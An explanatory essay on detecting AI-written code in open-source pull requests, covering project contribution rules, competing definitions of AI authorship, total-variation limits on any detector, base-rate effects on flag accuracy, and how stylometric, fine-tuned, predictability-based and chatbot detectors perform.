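# Detecting AI-written code, and whether a contribution's origin shows its quality

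## What is being detected, and what a contribution rule is meant to do

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. Much of it grows through changes that outsiders send in, and large language models (LLMs) now write many of those changes, wholly or partly. LLMs are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code and generate more of both one token, or word fragment, at a time. Projects have responded with written rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, read 281 of these rules and found that most permit AI help on conditions, while about one in seven forbids it for code.

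Under an origin rule, a project accepts or refuses a contribution based on whether AI produced it. To enforce the rule, the project needs a way to tell where code came from. Programs called detectors estimate this from the code itself. Whether detectors are good enough to enforce an origin rule is a separate question from whether knowing the origin is useful to a project that wants good code.

### How a project takes in code

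Contributors usually submit code through a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it becomes part of the software. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, describes the stages. A contributor makes a separate copy of the project, edits it, records the edits and opens the request. Automatic checks then build the program, run its tests and scan for known problems. A maintainer, who has authority over what goes into the project, reads and comments on the changed lines, may ask for revisions, and then merges the change or closes the request.

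Automated checks use machine time, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to read a change before knowing whether it deserves the attention. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) therefore models review as an investment under uncertainty. Review can be worthwhile because the change improves the software, because the reviewer protects the project's design, or because a newcomer learns enough to become a regular contributor. Before LLMs, the work needed to produce a plausible change was some evidence that the change was sound and that its contributor was worth teaching. LLMs make such a change easy to produce, but reading it takes as much work as before.

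### One bug fix, made six ways

Suppose a web shop lists its products ten to a page. With 25 products it should have three pages, but it has two, because the program divides 25 by ten and drops the remainder. The fix is one line that rounds up, plus a test to keep the bug from coming back.

A programmer can type this by hand, and no definition of "AI-written" will catch it.

With autocomplete, the programmer types part of a line and the editor suggests the rest, which the programmer can accept with one keystroke. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) ranks this lowest of six levels of autonomy because the programmer approves every suggestion before it enters the file. At OpenJDK, the project behind the open version of Java, whether the line counts as AI-written depends on the software that completes it. InfoQ (2026) reported that contributors there may use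 auto-completion only if it does not rely on language models or similar systems. The policy text quoted in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a forum thread about the programming language Rust, treats LLM output the same whether it comes from an editor or a chat window, but regards most completions as trivial. One participant in the thread, who has repetitive strain injury, was worried about losing the keystrokes that completion saves.

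The programmer might also write the line unaided and then ask a chatbot what could go wrong. The chatbot points out that a page size of zero will crash the program, so the programmer adds a check for it. The programmer typed all the code, but the idea for the check came from the model. OpenJDK allows private AI review of this kind. The software library shap, one of the projects that Hora and colleagues studied, has a category for cases where the user carried out guidance from the model.

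An expert might instead ask an LLM for a draft, delete half of it, move the calculation into a function the project already has and rewrite the test. The result is mixed-authorship code, which combines human and AI work. OpenJDK refuses a contribution in which someone has edited ten of 100 generated lines, because the rest is still generated. By that reasoning, editing 90 would not be enough either. The expert may also be unable to say which lines were generated. Developers who took part in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, described trouble telling generated code from their own.

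A coding agent is an LLM-based program that edits files, runs commands and can submit changes with little human input. In this example, the developer describes the bug, the agent finds the line, changes it and runs new tests with 0, 25 and 30 products, and the developer reads the result before opening the request. The model has written all the code, but under the *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a widely used compiler project, the contributor is always the author and fully accountable. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) takes the same view of whoever directs the work, however much of the code the agent produced.

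Last, someone pastes the bug report into the same agent and submits the output without reading it. This is low-effort generated code, though the line may be identical to the one the supervised agent produced.

A yes-or-no rule needs a cutoff in this range, and the choice of cutoff changes the answer for three of the six cases: the autocompleted line, the expert's reworked draft and the supervised agent's fix.

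| How the fix came about | Does it contain any LLM text? | Is most of it LLM text? | Did it go out unread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by hand | No | No | No |
| LLM autocomplete | Yes | Depends on the share | No |
| Written by hand, checked by AI | No | No | No |
| AI draft, reworked by an expert | Yes | Depends on the share | No |
| Coding agent, supervised and tested | Yes | Yes | No |
| One prompt, sent unread | Yes | Yes | Yes |

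Four of the six fixes are AI-written by the widest of these definitions, and one is by the narrowest. Some projects use finer scales. Kornia, a computer-vision library, asks contributors to declare one of three levels of AI involvement, but its maintainers admit that the line between "assisted" and "generated" is fuzzy and do not punish anyone over it. The Godot game engine project normally treats changes under 15 lines as trivial, so the page fix would be too small to matter regardless of how it was written.

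Researchers face the same difficulty. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) at Google used authorship records made byte by byte while programmers worked. They report that AI-generated changes made up nearly 70% of submitted code of known authorship by April 2026, but the figure combines autocomplete with agents, so it doesn't show how much code agents wrote on their own.

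Open-source projects have no such logs, so studies of them rely on traces such as branch names, bot accounts and co-author lines. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes an audit of 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made the substantive changes in 67.1%, a human in 6.2%, and both in 21.8%; the rest were unclear. One person did the labelling, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the audit shows that a trace does not establish who wrote the code. Agents may also help without leaving a trace, which is why *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) calls its comparison group only "primarily" human-authored.

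Supervision is even harder to see. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible feedback loop and no commits by reviewers in 288 of 364 merged agent pull requests. Developers may have supervised those agents before opening the pull requests, or nobody may have supervised them at all, and the public record may not show which.

### Four things a rule can be for

A maintainer who writes "no AI code" may want to keep LLM output out of the project because of its origin, however good the code is. Copyright is a common concern, and some projects object to how companies build the models.

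Other maintainers care about the quality of the code and suspect that AI lowers it. Still others want contributors who have made an effort and understand what they send. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reports that Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts AI help but tells people to stay away if they cannot explain their changes without AI. LLVM bars AI tools from the issues it sets aside for beginners because those issues are meant for people to learn from.

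The remaining aim is to limit the effort that review takes. Under LLVM's "golden rule", the project should gain more from a contribution than its maintainers put into reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier work that treats reviewers' attention as a shared resource, which easily generated code can exhaust. An origin rule can serve this aim indirectly, by using origin as a proxy for review effort. The photo manager immich asks people not to open LLM-generated pull requests because, in its maintainers' experience, such code needs a lot of back-and-forth. Such a rule works only to the extent that LLM-generated code does take more effort to review.

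A contribution's origin, its correctness, its sender's understanding and the time it takes to review need not go together. Suppose a person hurriedly types the page fix by hand and simply adds one to every page count. The shop now correctly shows three pages for 25 products, but it shows four for 30 products, which need only three. This code is wrong, yet it passes any origin rule because a person wrote it. The supervised agent's version is correct, and someone who knows the program tested it with 30 products and explained it, but it fails a strict origin rule. The unread version may also be correct. Its sender doesn't understand the code, but a reviewer can check one correct line in a minute. If the same line came in a needless rewrite of the whole file, it would be just as correct but take an afternoon to check.

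Effort doesn't indicate quality either. A beginner may spend a weekend on a poor fix that takes an hour to review, and a project that hopes to gain a contributor may consider that hour worthwhile.

In LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that accompanied the new rules, the project acknowledged that nuisance contributions had always been a problem, but it had managed without a formal ban until LLM-assisted ones increased during 2025.

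People use the term "AI slop" for all these complaints. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop and categorized the reasons they gave, sometimes several for one request. Maintainers cited an incorrect fix in 64 cases, an unreasonable size in 37 and an author who never replied in 20. They cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141, gave only their impression that the work looked like AI in 117, and gave no reason in 439. Two projects supplied about 42% of the sample, so the counts partly reflect those projects' habits. Raskin and colleagues also warn that maintainers may have mistaken inexperienced people's work for AI output. A "slop" label is therefore poor evidence of a contribution's origin and not much better evidence of its quality.

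### What counts as quality

Quality here has four parts, and the page fix can fail on any of them. Correctness means that the code does what it should, for 30 products as well as for 25. Security means that nobody can use the code to do harm. If visitors can set the page size in the web address and a zero crashes the shop, the code is insecure even though ordinary customers see the right number of pages. Fit with the project covers whether the maintainers want the change, whether it follows their conventions, and whether it suits the conditions the software runs under, including limits on speed and memory. Ease of maintenance means that the next programmer can understand the line and change it safely.

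Tran and colleagues use slightly different categories, with separate ones for efficiency and up-to-date use of the language. Their categories come from warnings that automatic tools can raise, and such tools provide little information about whether a project needed the change.

### How to count a detector's mistakes

If AI wrote 100 of the 1,000 pull requests a project receives, the base rate of AI-written pull requests is one in ten. A detector produces a false positive when it labels a hand-typed page fix as AI-written, and a false negative when it passes unread AI output as human-written.

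The likelihood that a flag is correct depends on the base rate, the share of pull requests that AI wrote. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 requests, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the 900 that people wrote. It would raise 135 flags, and 45 of them, one in three, would be wrong. If AI had written 500 of the 1,000, the same detector would raise 475 flags, and only 25 would be wrong.

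Studies usually summarize a detector's performance with a single score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random AI sample above a random human one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. At 0.9, the detector scores the AI sample higher in nine out of ten such pairs. AUROC does not determine how high a threshold a project should set before it acts.

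Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class of code, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a class balances the share of the detector's labels for that class that are right against the share of the class that it finds. If 900 of 1,000 requests are human-written, a detector that labels every request human is right 90% of the time. Its F1 is about 0.95 for human code and zero for AI code, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

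Distribution shift is a difference between the code a detector was trained on and the code it is used on, as when a detector trained on puzzle solutions has to judge repairs to an operating system. The example is realistic because existing test sets lean towards academic, puzzle-style problems, according to *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026). The paper also reports that these sets mostly treat each piece of code as wholly human or wholly AI.

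These scores also require a correct answer to compare with, and the expert's reworked draft has none until somebody chooses a definition of AI-written code. Flagging the draft is correct if any LLM text counts, but a false positive if only unread output does. Patterson and colleagues get around this by labelling individual lines. *AICD Bench* (2026), another test set, includes a task with separate labels for hybrid code and for model-generated code that imitates human code to fool the detector. Both approaches describe the code more fully, but a project with a yes-or-no rule would still have to decide which lines or labels break it.

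### Two questions

The first question is whether anyone can tell AI-written code from human-written code reliably enough to enforce a rule based on origin. The second is how much the code's origin reveals about its quality.

A perfect detector would let a project fully enforce its ban on AI-written code, but this wouldn't improve the project's code if AI-written and human-written fixes were equally good. If AI-written fixes were much worse on average but nobody could tell them apart from human-written ones, the project would have a reason for the ban but could apply it only by trusting what contributors declare. It might then do better to test the code directly.

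How much each answer matters depends on the project's aim. A project that refuses LLM output over copyright needs only the first answer, because its objection does not depend on how many defects the code has. If the aim is good code, the project needs both answers, and it also needs to know whether a reviewer can learn anything from the code's origin that tests and a careful reading have not already shown.

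## Mathematical limits on telling two sources of code apart

A detector that works from the code alone must rely on differences between what people and models write. If both would write the same line, that line doesn't help identify its source. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources differ, and it limits how well any possible detector can tell them apart.

### Measuring the distance

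Suppose there are three ways to write the page fix: call the language's round-up function, add nine before dividing by ten, or divide and then add a page if anything remains. Suppose also that people and a model choose among them in these proportions:

| Version of the fix | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Round-up function | 50% | 80% |
| Add nine, then divide | 30% | 15% |
| Check for a remainder | 20% | 5% |

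TV is half the sum of the differences between the two columns. Here that is half of 30 + 15 + 15 percentage points, or 0.30. In general,

TV(H, M) = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)|,

where x runs over every possible piece of code, H(x) is the chance that a person writes x and M(x) is the chance that the model does. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains TV through overlap. Taking the smaller number in each row gives an overlap of 50 + 15 + 5 = 70%, and TV is what is left. A TV of 0 means that the two sources are identical. A TV of 1 means that no piece of code could come from both.

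TV is also the largest gap between the chances that the two sources give to any set of outputs. In the example that set contains only the round-up function, which the model uses 80% of the time and people 50%. This second definition leads directly to a limit on detectors, because a detector with a fixed threshold simply picks out a set of outputs to flag. Its true-positive rate is the share of AI code in that set, and its false-positive rate is the share of human code in it. The gap between them cannot exceed TV, so

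true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI code is 0.5 and a project accepts false positives on 1% of human code, no detector can catch more than 51% of the AI code.

### What a given distance allows

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC. The curve behind that score plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It cannot rise above the false-positive rate plus TV, and it cannot rise above 1. The area under that ceiling gives

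AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

Sadasivan and colleagues were writing about prose, but their proof holds for any two distributions and so covers code too.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI code caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI code is 0.5, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.875, and a project that allows only 1% false positives can catch at most about half of the AI code. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

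These are upper limits, and even the best detector for a real pair of sources may fall well below them. In the page-fix example, the formula allows a detector to catch up to 31% of the model's fixes at 1% false positives. But people often write all three versions too, so the best a detector can do at that rate is flag one round-up fix in 50 at random, which catches 1.6% of the model's fixes. Sadasivan and colleagues also show that for any human distribution, some AI distribution reaches the AUROC limit, so nobody can lower the limit without knowing more about the two sources.

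The formulas treat "people" as one source with one set of habits. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) analyzes the case where writers differ and the assessor doesn't know the habits of the person being assessed. Suppose one student in ten writes so much like the model that the TV between them is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of those students' own essays, which alone brings the average false-positive rate to at least 7.5%. Suppose instead that the university wants no student to face a false-positive rate above 1%. If the student closest to the model is at a TV of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

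Garland chose these numbers for illustration. The reasoning also applies to a software project, where a maintainer usually knows nothing about a newcomer's habits. Contributors who write plain, conventional code, as project style guides often require, would be most at risk.

### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is too pessimistic when a detector has more than one sample. Their example is deciding whether a bot or a person runs a Twitter account with many posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between collections of bot posts and collections of human posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows.

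In the page-fix example, the TV for a single fix is 0.30. If the same source fixed the same kind of bug repeatedly, choosing independently each time, the TV would be 0.39 for two fixes and above 0.94 for 50. One round-up function is weak evidence, but 40 in 50 fixes would point strongly to the model.

Chakraborty and colleagues also work out how many samples the best detector needs. To reach an AUROC of A, the number must grow at least in proportion to

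(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A)),

where TV is the distance for a single sample. Halving the TV therefore quadruples the number of samples. In one of their experiments, on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one.

The reply is consistent with the limit because it applies the same formula to a larger observation, using the total variation distance between collections of samples instead of between single samples. In their survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, which shares several authors with the reply, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out that how much text is available from a single source depends on the application, which for an origin rule is a pull request.

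### Whether a pull request is enough

Enforcing an origin rule usually means judging a single contribution, which may be short. The page fix, for example, is one line and a test. A longer patch can improve the best possible detector's accuracy and never makes it worse, but Schnell notes that extra length alone does not guarantee that the error falls towards zero.

The lines of a patch depend on one another. Once the programmer has named a variable `pageCount`, every later line that uses it must repeat the name, so ten appearances reflect one choice. Similarly, the test depends largely on the fix. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent samples, in which the number of samples needed includes extra terms that grow with the size of each related group and the strength of the dependence inside it. Detection remains possible in principle, but it takes more samples, which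 a six-line patch can't provide.

The assumption of a single source fails most clearly for mixed-authorship code. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives a version of the many-samples argument in which part of the AI text is human-like. If half of the AI text is human-like, the effective distance between the two sources halves, and a detector needs about four times as much text because the evidence needed grows with the inverse square of the distance.

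The AI part of a mixed file may also be harder to recognise than the same amount of AI code on its own. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, explain that a model filling a gap in a human-written file adopts the naming and layout of the code around it. They also found that the AI-written stretches in Patterson and colleagues' test set of mixed human and AI code have a median length of two lines.

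However, there is good evidence that short code does carry style. *Git Blame Who?* (Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues, 2017) trained a classifier to identify the authors of C++ fragments, averaging 4.9 lines, written by 106 programmers in public projects. It was right for 70 to 73% of single fragments, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 95% with two fragments from the same account and 99% with 15, much as expected from the many-samples argument. The fragments it got wrong tended to be shorter, and many were trivial. In a smaller set of 15 programmers, it misattributed 43% of the one-line fragments.

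But Dauber and colleagues had at least 150 fragments from each programmer, whereas a first-time contributor has no history in the project. Someone with a long history may have written some changes by hand and generated others, so their account may not be a single source. Even strong evidence that an account usually sends AI code would not establish whether AI wrote the patch under review, which is what the maintainer has to decide.

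### Why code leaves less room for style

Code gives a writer fewer ways to say the same thing than prose does, partly because a compiler rejects anything outside a strict grammar. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is roughly how hard the next token is to predict, on average, for a model trained on similar text. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that earlier studies found the entropy of Java to be about 3 to 4 bits lower than that of English. Each bit is a factor of two, so Java is about 8 to 16 times more predictable.

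Grammar only partly explains why code is more repetitive than English. In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) removed keywords, operators and punctuation from Java and the corresponding function words from English, then compared what remained. In another test, they gave the models the full grammatical structure of both languages. Java was still more repetitive in both tests. They suggest that programmers keep to familiar forms because code is hard to write and read. They found similar repetition in legal and technical English and in the writing of language learners, which they consider consistent with their explanation, but not proof of it.

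Projects further limit how a contributor can write a change. Many run a formatter, a program that rewrites spacing and line breaks to a fixed standard. *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024) describes running one called Black on both human and AI samples so that a classifier could not rely on layout. A project that formats every contribution removes the same clues. Project conventions also settle how to name things and which existing functions to use. A small bug may then have only a few sensible fixes, and sometimes just one. Xu and colleagues report pairs in their data where the human and AI versions are identical byte for byte, so no detector that works from the code alone can tell them apart.

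For such reasons, *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) reports a general belief that AI code is harder to detect than AI prose. The argument is plausible, but it depends on compilers, formatters and conventions pushing people and models towards the *same* code. Low entropy alone does not make two sources alike. If people always added nine before dividing and the model always called the round-up function, both would be perfectly predictable and the TV would be 1.

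Removing formatting differences does not make AI-written and human-written code indistinguishable. When Xu and colleagues removed every difference in formatting, their detector's AUROC fell by only 0.035, so it relied mostly on other features. Comments, which are prose, were an important one. Without them, the detector caught less than half as many AI-involved files at a 1% false positive rate. A one-line fix with no comment has neither layout nor prose for a detector to use.

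### How large the distance is

None of these theorems gives the TV for a current model and a real project. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that TV is extremely difficult to estimate from samples because there are so many possible texts. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in ordinary web text with those in the output of GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. The estimated TV was lower for larger models. But this grouping hides differences between tokens in the same group, and we can infer very little from GPT-2's prose about how a 2026 coding agent writes C++.

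Better models also won't necessarily write code that is closer to human code. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that as models that imitate human text become more advanced, the total variation distance (TV) between their output and human text will shrink. But developers of coding models want programs that work, and a model can get better at writing those while still producing patterns that are rare in human code.

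Garland shows that a detector's results can be evidence that two particular sources of code are far apart, but not that they are close. If a classifier is right with frequency *a* on equal numbers of human and AI samples, then TV is at least 2*a* − 1. A classifier that is right 90% of the time therefore proves a TV of at least 0.8 for the data it was tested on. One that is right 55% of the time proves only that TV is at least 0.1, and the true value could be 0.9 if the classifier is poor. Success with one model and one set of programmers also doesn't show that other pairs are far apart, since models and programmers vary and keep changing.

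The limits also apply only to finished code. A model's provider can deliberately increase the TV by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the model's output. Maintainers can get further evidence by asking the contributor questions. Schnell argues that an examiner who bases each question about an essay on the previous answer may learn things that the finished text does not contain. Similarly, a maintainer can ask why the page fix handles a page size of zero as it does. However, the contributor could pass the question to a chatbot, and a good answer shows that somebody understands the line but doesn't establish who typed it.

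### What a flag is worth

Suppose that TV is large enough for the detector imagined earlier, which catches 90% of AI contributions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. By the first inequality, this requires a TV of at least 0.85. At a base rate of *b*, the share of its flags that are correct is

0.90*b* / (0.90*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)).

For 1,000 contributions, the average results are:

| Base rate | AI contributions flagged | Human contributions flagged | Total flagged | Flags that are correct |
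|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 | 92.5 | 49% |
| 30% | 270 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 305 | 89% |
| 80% | 720 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 730 | 99% |

At a base rate of 5%, a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If the TV were 0.5, a detector with the same 5% false positive rate could catch at most 55% of AI code, and at best 37% of its flags would be correct. Because the chance that a flag is correct depends on the base rate, a tool's report that a patch is "98% AI-generated" cannot be read as a 98% chance that AI wrote it unless the tool's makers assumed a base rate that fits the project.

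Flags are more often correct further down the table because there are fewer human contributions to flag by mistake, not because the detector is better. Each human contribution has the same 5% chance of being wrongly flagged in every row, even where 99% of flags are correct.

If 80% of contributions are AI-written, a project that rejects every flagged contribution turns away 730 out of 1,000. Nearly all of them do break the rule, but they include careful, tested work as well as output the contributor never read. A project that objects to AI code on copyright grounds may accept that loss, but one that wanted better code would be rejecting most of its contributions without checking any of them for defects. About 30% of the contributions that got through (80 of 270) would still be AI-written.

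The base rate also depends on the definition of AI-written. It is higher if every autocompleted line counts than if only AI output the contributor didn't read counts. A ban on AI code may also lower the base rate. If contributors who respect the ban stop sending AI code, a larger share of the remaining flags will fall on people who wrote their own code.

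## How automatic detectors work and how they score on familiar code

Researchers have tried four main ways to detect AI-written code: counting features of style, training a neural network on labelled code, measuring how predictable the code is to a language model, and prompting a general-purpose LLM to classify it. Detectors trained on labelled samples often score around 95% or higher on familiar code, meaning code from the same kinds of sources and the same AI models as the training samples. Detectors without such training have often done little better than guessing.

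### One function, written twice

Suppose a programmer turns the page fix into a small Python function:

```python
def pages(n, per=10):
    return -(-n // per)
```

An LLM might write the same function like this:

```python
def calculate_page_count(total_products: int, page_size: int = 10) -> int:
    """Return the number of pages needed to show all products."""
    return math.ceil(total_products / page_size)
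```

Both versions return 3 for either 25 or 30 products. The programmer's version uses `//`, which rounds down, so it makes the number negative before dividing and flips the sign afterwards to round up. The LLM's version calls the library's round-up function, declares the type of each value and includes a one-line description.

This pair is invented, but real pairs differ in similar ways. *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) shows two functions that rotate a point. A person named theirs `rotate` and wrote out the conversion from degrees to radians. ChatGPT named its version `rotate_coordinate`, declared the types and called a library function for the conversion. The lines that do the rotation are almost the same.

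### Counting features of style

A feature-based detector turns code into a list of counts. For the two page functions, the list might include these:

| Feature | `pages` | `calculate_page_count` |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the function's name | 5 | 20 |
| Declared types | 0 | 3 |
| Lines of description | 0 | 1 |
| Average leading spaces per line | 2 | 2.7 |
| Levels of nesting in the returned expression | 4 | 3 |

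The last row comes from the syntax tree, which represents how a program's parts nest inside one another. A classifier then learns which combinations of counts are typical of each source. Any single count is weak evidence. In the Python code that Xu, Ni and colleagues collected, function names average 17.6 characters in ChatGPT's code and 13.6 in people's.

Combining these counts can work very well. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.995 using 600,000 samples, mostly Python. The most useful features were leading spaces and tabs, the share of blank lines and the estimated depth of the syntax tree.

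However, indentation also depends on the programmer's editor, and blank lines can depend on the project's formatter. Long names and a description above every function may come from a style guide or a strict teacher. Researchers can also create a difference through how they collect samples. If the human samples came from projects that indent with tabs, a detector could score well by recognising those projects.

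Detectors use more than layout, as the formatting test in *From Tokens to Files* showed. An older test in *ChatGPT Code Detection* used about 31,000 Python solutions to programming problems, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The best classifier using seven simple counts, mostly of layout, was right 88.5% of the time. After a formatter had processed every sample, the best accuracy with these counts fell to 80.5%.

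A classifier based on how often each token appears did much better. It classified 98.3% of samples correctly before formatting and 94.0% after, so it too relied mostly on features other than formatting. Still, its error rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0%, which would matter to people whose code it wrongly flagged.

The same researchers also tried a simpler calculation. For each token, they worked out how common it was in human and in AI code, then multiplied the results as if the tokens were independent. This method was right 87.8% of the time before formatting and 86.1% after. It used an average of 144 tokens per program, far more than a reader could weigh by eye.

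Token frequencies also depend on the task, the libraries a project uses and the tutorial a programmer learned from. The researchers kept all solutions to a given problem together, in either the training data or the test data. When they split the solutions at random, most classifiers were about four points more accurate, presumably because they had already learned something about the test problems.

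### Training an encoder on labelled code

An encoder is a neural network that turns a piece of code into a long list of numbers, so that similar pieces get similar numbers. To make a detector, researchers take an encoder already trained on large amounts of code and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on samples labelled "human" or "AI" until it predicts the labels well. They don't have to choose the features, but it is hard to know which ones the detector uses.

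CodeGPTSensor, the detector that Xu, Ni and colleagues built, adds contrastive training, which pushes the two kinds of code apart. The encoder processes a function twice, with a random tenth of its internal values switched off each time, which gives two slightly different lists of numbers. It also processes a function with the opposite label. Training then reduces

loss = max(d(same) − d(opposite) + 1, 0),

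where d(same) is the distance between the two lists for the same function and d(opposite) is the distance to the function with the other label. If these distances are 0.1 and 0.4, the loss is 0.7. It reaches zero only when the opposite function is at least 1 further away than the copy. The encoder would thus learn to place `pages` far from `calculate_page_count`, even though they do the same job. A final layer turns the numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function, and the detector flags anything above 0.5.

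Xu, Ni and colleagues trained and tested their detector, CodeGPTSensor, on pairs of human and AI-written functions. They took the human functions from about 17,000 GitHub projects, and in April 2023 they gave GPT-3.5 a description of each one and asked it to write the code. This produced about 288,000 pairs in Python and 222,000 in Java. CodeGPTSensor correctly classified 99.2% of the Python test functions and 96.7% of the Java test functions from this collection. Developers who judged a few of these functions did no better than chance.

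The reported scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the human-written Python functions and 4.2% of the Java ones. If 5% of Java functions were AI-written, about 45% of those it flagged would be human-written.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is so old, but they also show how much a detector's accuracy depends on training on similar code. One existing detector, trained on ChatGPT's written answers to questions, classified only 49% of the Python functions correctly. After fine-tuning on this collection, it classified 98% correctly.

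Some of the difference between the human and GPT-3.5 functions may come from how Xu, Ni and colleagues built the collection. The human functions came from real projects and often used those projects' own components. GPT-3.5 was given only a short description, so it relied on common libraries and sometimes left a placeholder for missing details. Its Python functions averaged 8.1 lines, while the human ones averaged 13.7. A detector could therefore do well by recognising code written without knowledge of the project. A coding agent can read the whole project, so its code may not have this weakness.

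Placeholder comments such as "replace with your implementation" explain little of the result. When the researchers removed all comments, accuracy was still 97.3% for Python and 96.4% for Java. But even without comments, the AI-written functions were still short and lacked project details.

Contrastive training itself raised the F1 score for Python only slightly, from 0.986 to 0.992. *LLMSniffer* (Dihan and Muhtasim, 2026) used a different version, which trains the model to represent all samples with the same label similarly, instead of two copies of one function. Its detector correctly classified 94.65% of 318 Python solutions to contest problems, half of them written by GPT-4. An older detector based on 140 hand-chosen features had reached 91%.

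Dihan and Muhtasim credit contrastive training for the improvement, but their evidence is weak. On another test set, with code from a different source than the training data, contrastive training with a simple final layer gave the same 70% accuracy as the older method. Accuracy rose to 78% only after they removed comments and used a more complex final layer. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped.

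### Testing how predictable the code is

An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next token, so it can calculate how likely it would have been to produce a given piece of code. The simplest tests average the probabilities of all the tokens and flag code that is unusually predictable. Because these tests need no labelled training samples, they can't pick up accidental differences between a training set of human code and one of AI code.

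DetectGPT, a test designed for prose, adds a comparison. A second model makes small changes to the text, and the test calculates

score = log p(x) − average of log p(x′),

where p(x) is the probability of the original and p(x′) is the probability of a changed copy. An LLM tends to choose wording that it considers likely, so most changes make its own text less likely. Changes to human text may move the probability in either direction.

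Suppose log p is −20 for `calculate_page_count` and averages −29 for copies with a few tokens changed. The score is the difference, 9, which suggests that AI wrote the code. If log p is −31 for `pages` and averages −30 for its copies, the score is −1, which suggests that a person wrote it.

Code causes problems for this method because a small random change can break a working program, and the broken version would look unlikely whoever wrote the original. A version called DetectGPT4Code therefore makes its changes with a model trained on code, and scores only the end of the program, where the earlier lines leave fewer choices. Companies also rarely publish the probabilities from their models, so the test has to use a smaller, open model instead.

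According to *ChatGPT Code Detection*, earlier studies reported an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 for DetectGPT on prose but 0.50 to 0.60 on code. DetectGPT4Code reached 0.70 to 0.80 on a set of 267 code samples. Xu, Ni and colleagues tested it on their much larger collection, where it scored 0.505 for Python and 0.500 for Java, no better than guessing. They used a small stand-in model and standard settings, and they think careful tuning would help.

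Even a well-tuned test would mistake some ordinary code for AI code. Many programmers would write `math.ceil(total_products / page_size)` because it is the obvious way to round up. Well-known functions copied from a textbook or an older project would also look predictable, because they were probably in the scoring model's training data.

### Asking a general LLM

Another option is to paste the code into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. In August 2024, Xu, Ni and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 Python functions and 100 Java functions, asking for a true-or-false answer on each. In each language, humans had written half the functions and GPT-3.5 the other half. GPT-4 was right for 52% of the Python functions and 50% of the Java ones. It labelled nearly everything human, catching two of the 50 AI functions in Python and none in Java. On the same samples, CodeGPTSensor was right for 98% in Python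 and 94% in Java.

GPT-4 has long been out of date, so this small test doesn't show how a 2026 model would do. But a better model might still base its answer on anything it associates with AI code, such as tidy comments or long names, which a careful person can also produce. Even if the chatbot explains its answer confidently, a project would need to measure its error rate on code of known origin, as with any other detector.

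### Ten detectors on the same code

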